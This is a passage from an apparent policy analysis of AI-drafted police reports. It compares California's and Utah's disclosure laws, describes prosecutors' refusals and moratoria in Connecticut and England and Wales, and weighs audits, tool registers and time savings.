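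A police force could also mark machine-written passages in the finished report, for instance with shading. Prosecutors and defence lawyers would see the marks without requesting a separate file. But the marks may disappear when an officer pastes the text into another system, and authorship becomes unclear after editing. If the software wrote "a knife" and the officer changed it to "a kitchen knife", the phrase has two authors. It may be more useful to mark where each fact came from, such as the recording or the officer's observation.

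### California's and Utah's laws

California and Utah have passed laws on AI-written police reports. Governor Newsom approved California's on October 10, 2025 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 524*, 2025), and Utah's took effect on May 7, 2025 (Utah Legislature, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Documents covered | Official reports drafted with AI from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | Any police report or other law enforcement record written with generative AI |
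| Notice in the document | Yes, naming each program | Yes |
| Officer's declaration | Has reviewed the report, and its facts are true and correct | Has read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| First draft | Agency keeps it as long as the report | No requirement |
| Log of edits | No requirement | No requirement |
| Recording | Agency must identify any it used | No requirement |
| Version of the model | No requirement | No requirement |

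Utah's law covers more documents than California's, although California's preserves much more evidence. An officer in Utah who asks a chatbot to summarise a case from typed notes must disclose having done so. California's definition of AI applies to systems that draft reports from recordings or dictation, so the same summary would probably fall outside its law.

The final text of California's law requires an audit trail that identifies only the recordings and the person who used the AI. It does not require a record of changes to the draft, although the Federation of American Scientists says it does. An earlier version, reprinted in the California Assembly committee's analysis, would also have required the audit trail to identify anyone who changed the report. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), confirms that the Assembly narrowed the audit trail.

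A lawyer with the first draft and the final report can still work out what changed, but not always who changed it or when. The law does not require police to keep the recording for as long as they keep the report. If they delete it, as other rules may allow, the audit trail will identify a recording that no longer exists. The law gives the defence no new right to see the draft, so access depends on the ordinary rules of discovery.

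The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed the bill. It argued that a notice on every page would make reports look unreliable even if officers had used AI only to correct grammar, and that storage, training and record-keeping would be expensive. The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, replied that Draft One already had everything the bill required and that departments only had to change its settings.

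The association was too optimistic, because Draft One did not yet keep first drafts. Axon has since added an option to keep them, which weakens the objection about cost, at least for its customers. The concern about grammar tools also seems exaggerated, because the final text narrowly defines the systems it covers. The risk of stigma is more serious, because a defence lawyer can mention the notice whether or not the software made an error.

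A notice alone gives the reader very little information. Suppose two reports have the same notice. The officer dictated all of the first, and the software only improved the wording. The software wrote all of the second from a recording and added a threat that nobody made. A prosecutor who sees only the finished reports cannot tell which is which. In the Gilbert case, ABC15 reports that the officer disclosed using Draft One and called the narrative "an accurate representation of my recollection", although the software drafts from audio.

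A law based on notices also depends on officers' honesty. An officer who secretly uses a chatbot will leave no notice, and a supervisor is unlikely to spot the chatbot's use.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police agencies to publish their policies on generative AI. The Senate passed it with no votes against. The House struck its enacting clause on March 6, 2026, which stopped the bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The 2025 law remains in place.

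### Refusals and pauses

Prosecutors can stop AI drafts from reaching the courts by refusing to accept them, as those in King County, Washington, have done. In a memo quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, they warned that certifying a false report would be devastating for the case and for the officer. The Federation adds that defence lawyers could raise the error whenever that officer later testified. The office does not seem to have announced that it has lifted the restriction.

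Connecticut went further. By April 2026 Griffin had imposed a statewide moratorium on using AI "to draft, author and/or narrate criminal reports", with the support of the State Police and the police chiefs' association. He wanted time to test the software and write rules. The head of the chiefs' association thought that fewer than five departments had explored such tools, so the disruption was probably small. There seems to be no report that the moratorium has ended.

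Connecticut's public defenders had proposed a law requiring police to label AI-written reports, sign every page and keep all drafts, which is more than California requires. Mahony writes that the moratorium made the proposal moot. If Griffin lifts the moratorium before anyone adopts similar rules, officers could return to the software without those safeguards.

Alex Murray, the head of Police.AI, stopped only some projects in England and Wales, although IBTimes UK reported in June 2026 that police had been "ordered to halt" the use of AI in court statements. His unit wanted the pause to last until adequate controls existed, according to ABC Color's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales que no use la* (2026).

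Thorne still described the pause as current in August, and nobody appears to have announced its end. Murray said that AI in criminal justice must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". That standard of proof for convictions is hard to convert into an error rate for software. Anyone publishing a test would have to specify how many errors are acceptable and whether an invented weapon counts the same as a wrong street name.

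It is also unclear how well forces' own rules work. Murray said that all forces tell officers to check everything Copilot produces. But in October Rachel Watson, head of the IOPC, said it would be concerning if some forces did not yet have a robust policy, and asked for training in how to use AI in practice. Luck reports in *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* that she also warned misuse could cause trials to collapse.

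All these restrictions are harder to enforce than to announce. An officer barred from using an approved tool can paste notes into a free chatbot, which leaves the force with no draft or log. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends that departments explicitly forbid public AI systems, even if they have not adopted a tool of their own. Others have asked for restraint rather than a ban, such as the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, who advised police in September 2026 to "be cautious" (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

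### Auditing reports and registering tools

A police department can measure its own errors by comparing a random sample of filed reports with the recordings. According to the Federation of American Scientists, police in Boulder tried a monthly audit of this kind. Oklahoma City compared AI-assisted reports with ones officers wrote. That comparison can show differences in length or detail, but someone must also check the recording to determine which report is correct.

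An audit that uses a small sample can miss rare errors. If 5% of a department's reports contain a material error, a sample of 30 has about a 79% chance of including at least one. If the rate is 1%, the chance falls to about 26%, so several months without an error would not prove that the software was safe. The chance of catching an error is lower still, because the person checking may not notice it.

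An audit happens after the officer has filed the report, and perhaps after the defendant has pleaded guilty. It can protect that defendant only if the department tells the prosecutor about the error and the prosecutor tells the defence. It can also protect later defendants if the department changes its software or training.

Small departments would struggle to do this work alone. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the US Justice Department test every major product and publish the results, as another federal agency does for facial recognition. Police.AI has a similar task in Britain. An announcement before its launch, *New 115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, promised strict testing and a public register of the AI each force uses.

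New York is also considering a register. WKBW reports that lawmakers at a hearing before two state Assembly committees discussed a proposal to require police departments to publish which AI systems they use and to document when those tools play a part in a criminal investigation. The proposal would not ban any of the tools. It is still pending, and several lawmakers expect to introduce other proposals in the session that begins in January.

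Pauline Sernik, a public defender, said at the hearing that a defendant who does not know facial recognition made him a suspect cannot question whether it picked the right person. For an AI-drafted report, though, a lawyer would learn from the register only which software to ask about, and would still need the draft and the recording to find an invented sentence.

### The case for continuing

The strongest evidence that AI is useful to police comes from searching large amounts of material rather than writing reports. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* describes a kidnapping case in which software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours. An officer watching for eight hours a day would have needed 100 working days. Without AI, most of the footage may go unwatched.

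Searching also makes some errors easier to catch. If software reports that a suspect appears at 14:20, an investigator can watch the clip, but nobody may ever know if the software misses a clip that shows the suspect somewhere else. The Home Office says the kidnapping case ended in an early guilty plea but does not say what the software missed, so the case is good evidence of speed but weak evidence of accuracy.

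The same tools can help defendants. Raymond Tierney, the district attorney of Suffolk County, New York, told the hearing about a man who had insisted he was innocent of a shooting. Investigators used AI-assisted tools to review the evidence and concluded that he had not committed the crime, and prosecutors dropped the charges. WKBW does not specify which tools they used, and one case does not establish how often this happens. But a general ban on AI in investigations would take this help away from people like him.

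Murray makes a similar distinction. He favours AI for analysing CCTV, processing large volumes of digital evidence, and reviewing child abuse material that would distress officers. His centre's pilots, in up to ten forces, go further and will help officers sort and summarise digital evidence and prepare it for disclosure. The Home Office plans to extend the pilots to all forces in 2027. A mistake in a disclosure summary could hide a message that would clear a suspect, so these uses need audits as much as report writing does.

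The main argument for report-writing software is that it saves time. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey in which 62% of officers said they spent more than two hours a day on reports, and 14% more than four. It argues that many departments would benefit even if AI saved each officer only tens of minutes a week. The Manchester trial found no saving, but it could have missed one that small.

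Some safeguards would take little enough time to preserve such a saving. Suppose a department files 600 AI-assisted reports a month and audits 30 of them, at an hour each. Saving three minutes per report would make up for the 30 hours of auditing. If officers instead replayed a 20-minute recording for every report, they would spend 200 hours and would have to save 20 minutes per report to break even. Automatic checks and links to the recording could reduce that time if they proved reliable.

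Keeping drafts takes little effort once the software can do it, but using them creates work. Prosecutors have to review and disclose the extra versions, defence lawyers have to read them, and officers have to explain the differences in court. Thorne argues that checking AI text against the original evidence may be a necessary burden, because someone must be able to say where the evidence came from. This argument is persuasive for arrests and serious charges, where an invented detail can affect a person's liberty. For a minor traffic report, a department could reasonably accept a lighter check.

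The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with reports in which errors do less harm and expanding only after a careful assessment. New Haven, Connecticut, has tested Draft One on low-priority calls that did not lead to an arrest. Because such calls are often short and simple, good results would be weak evidence that the software could handle a detective's long interview with a frightened witness.
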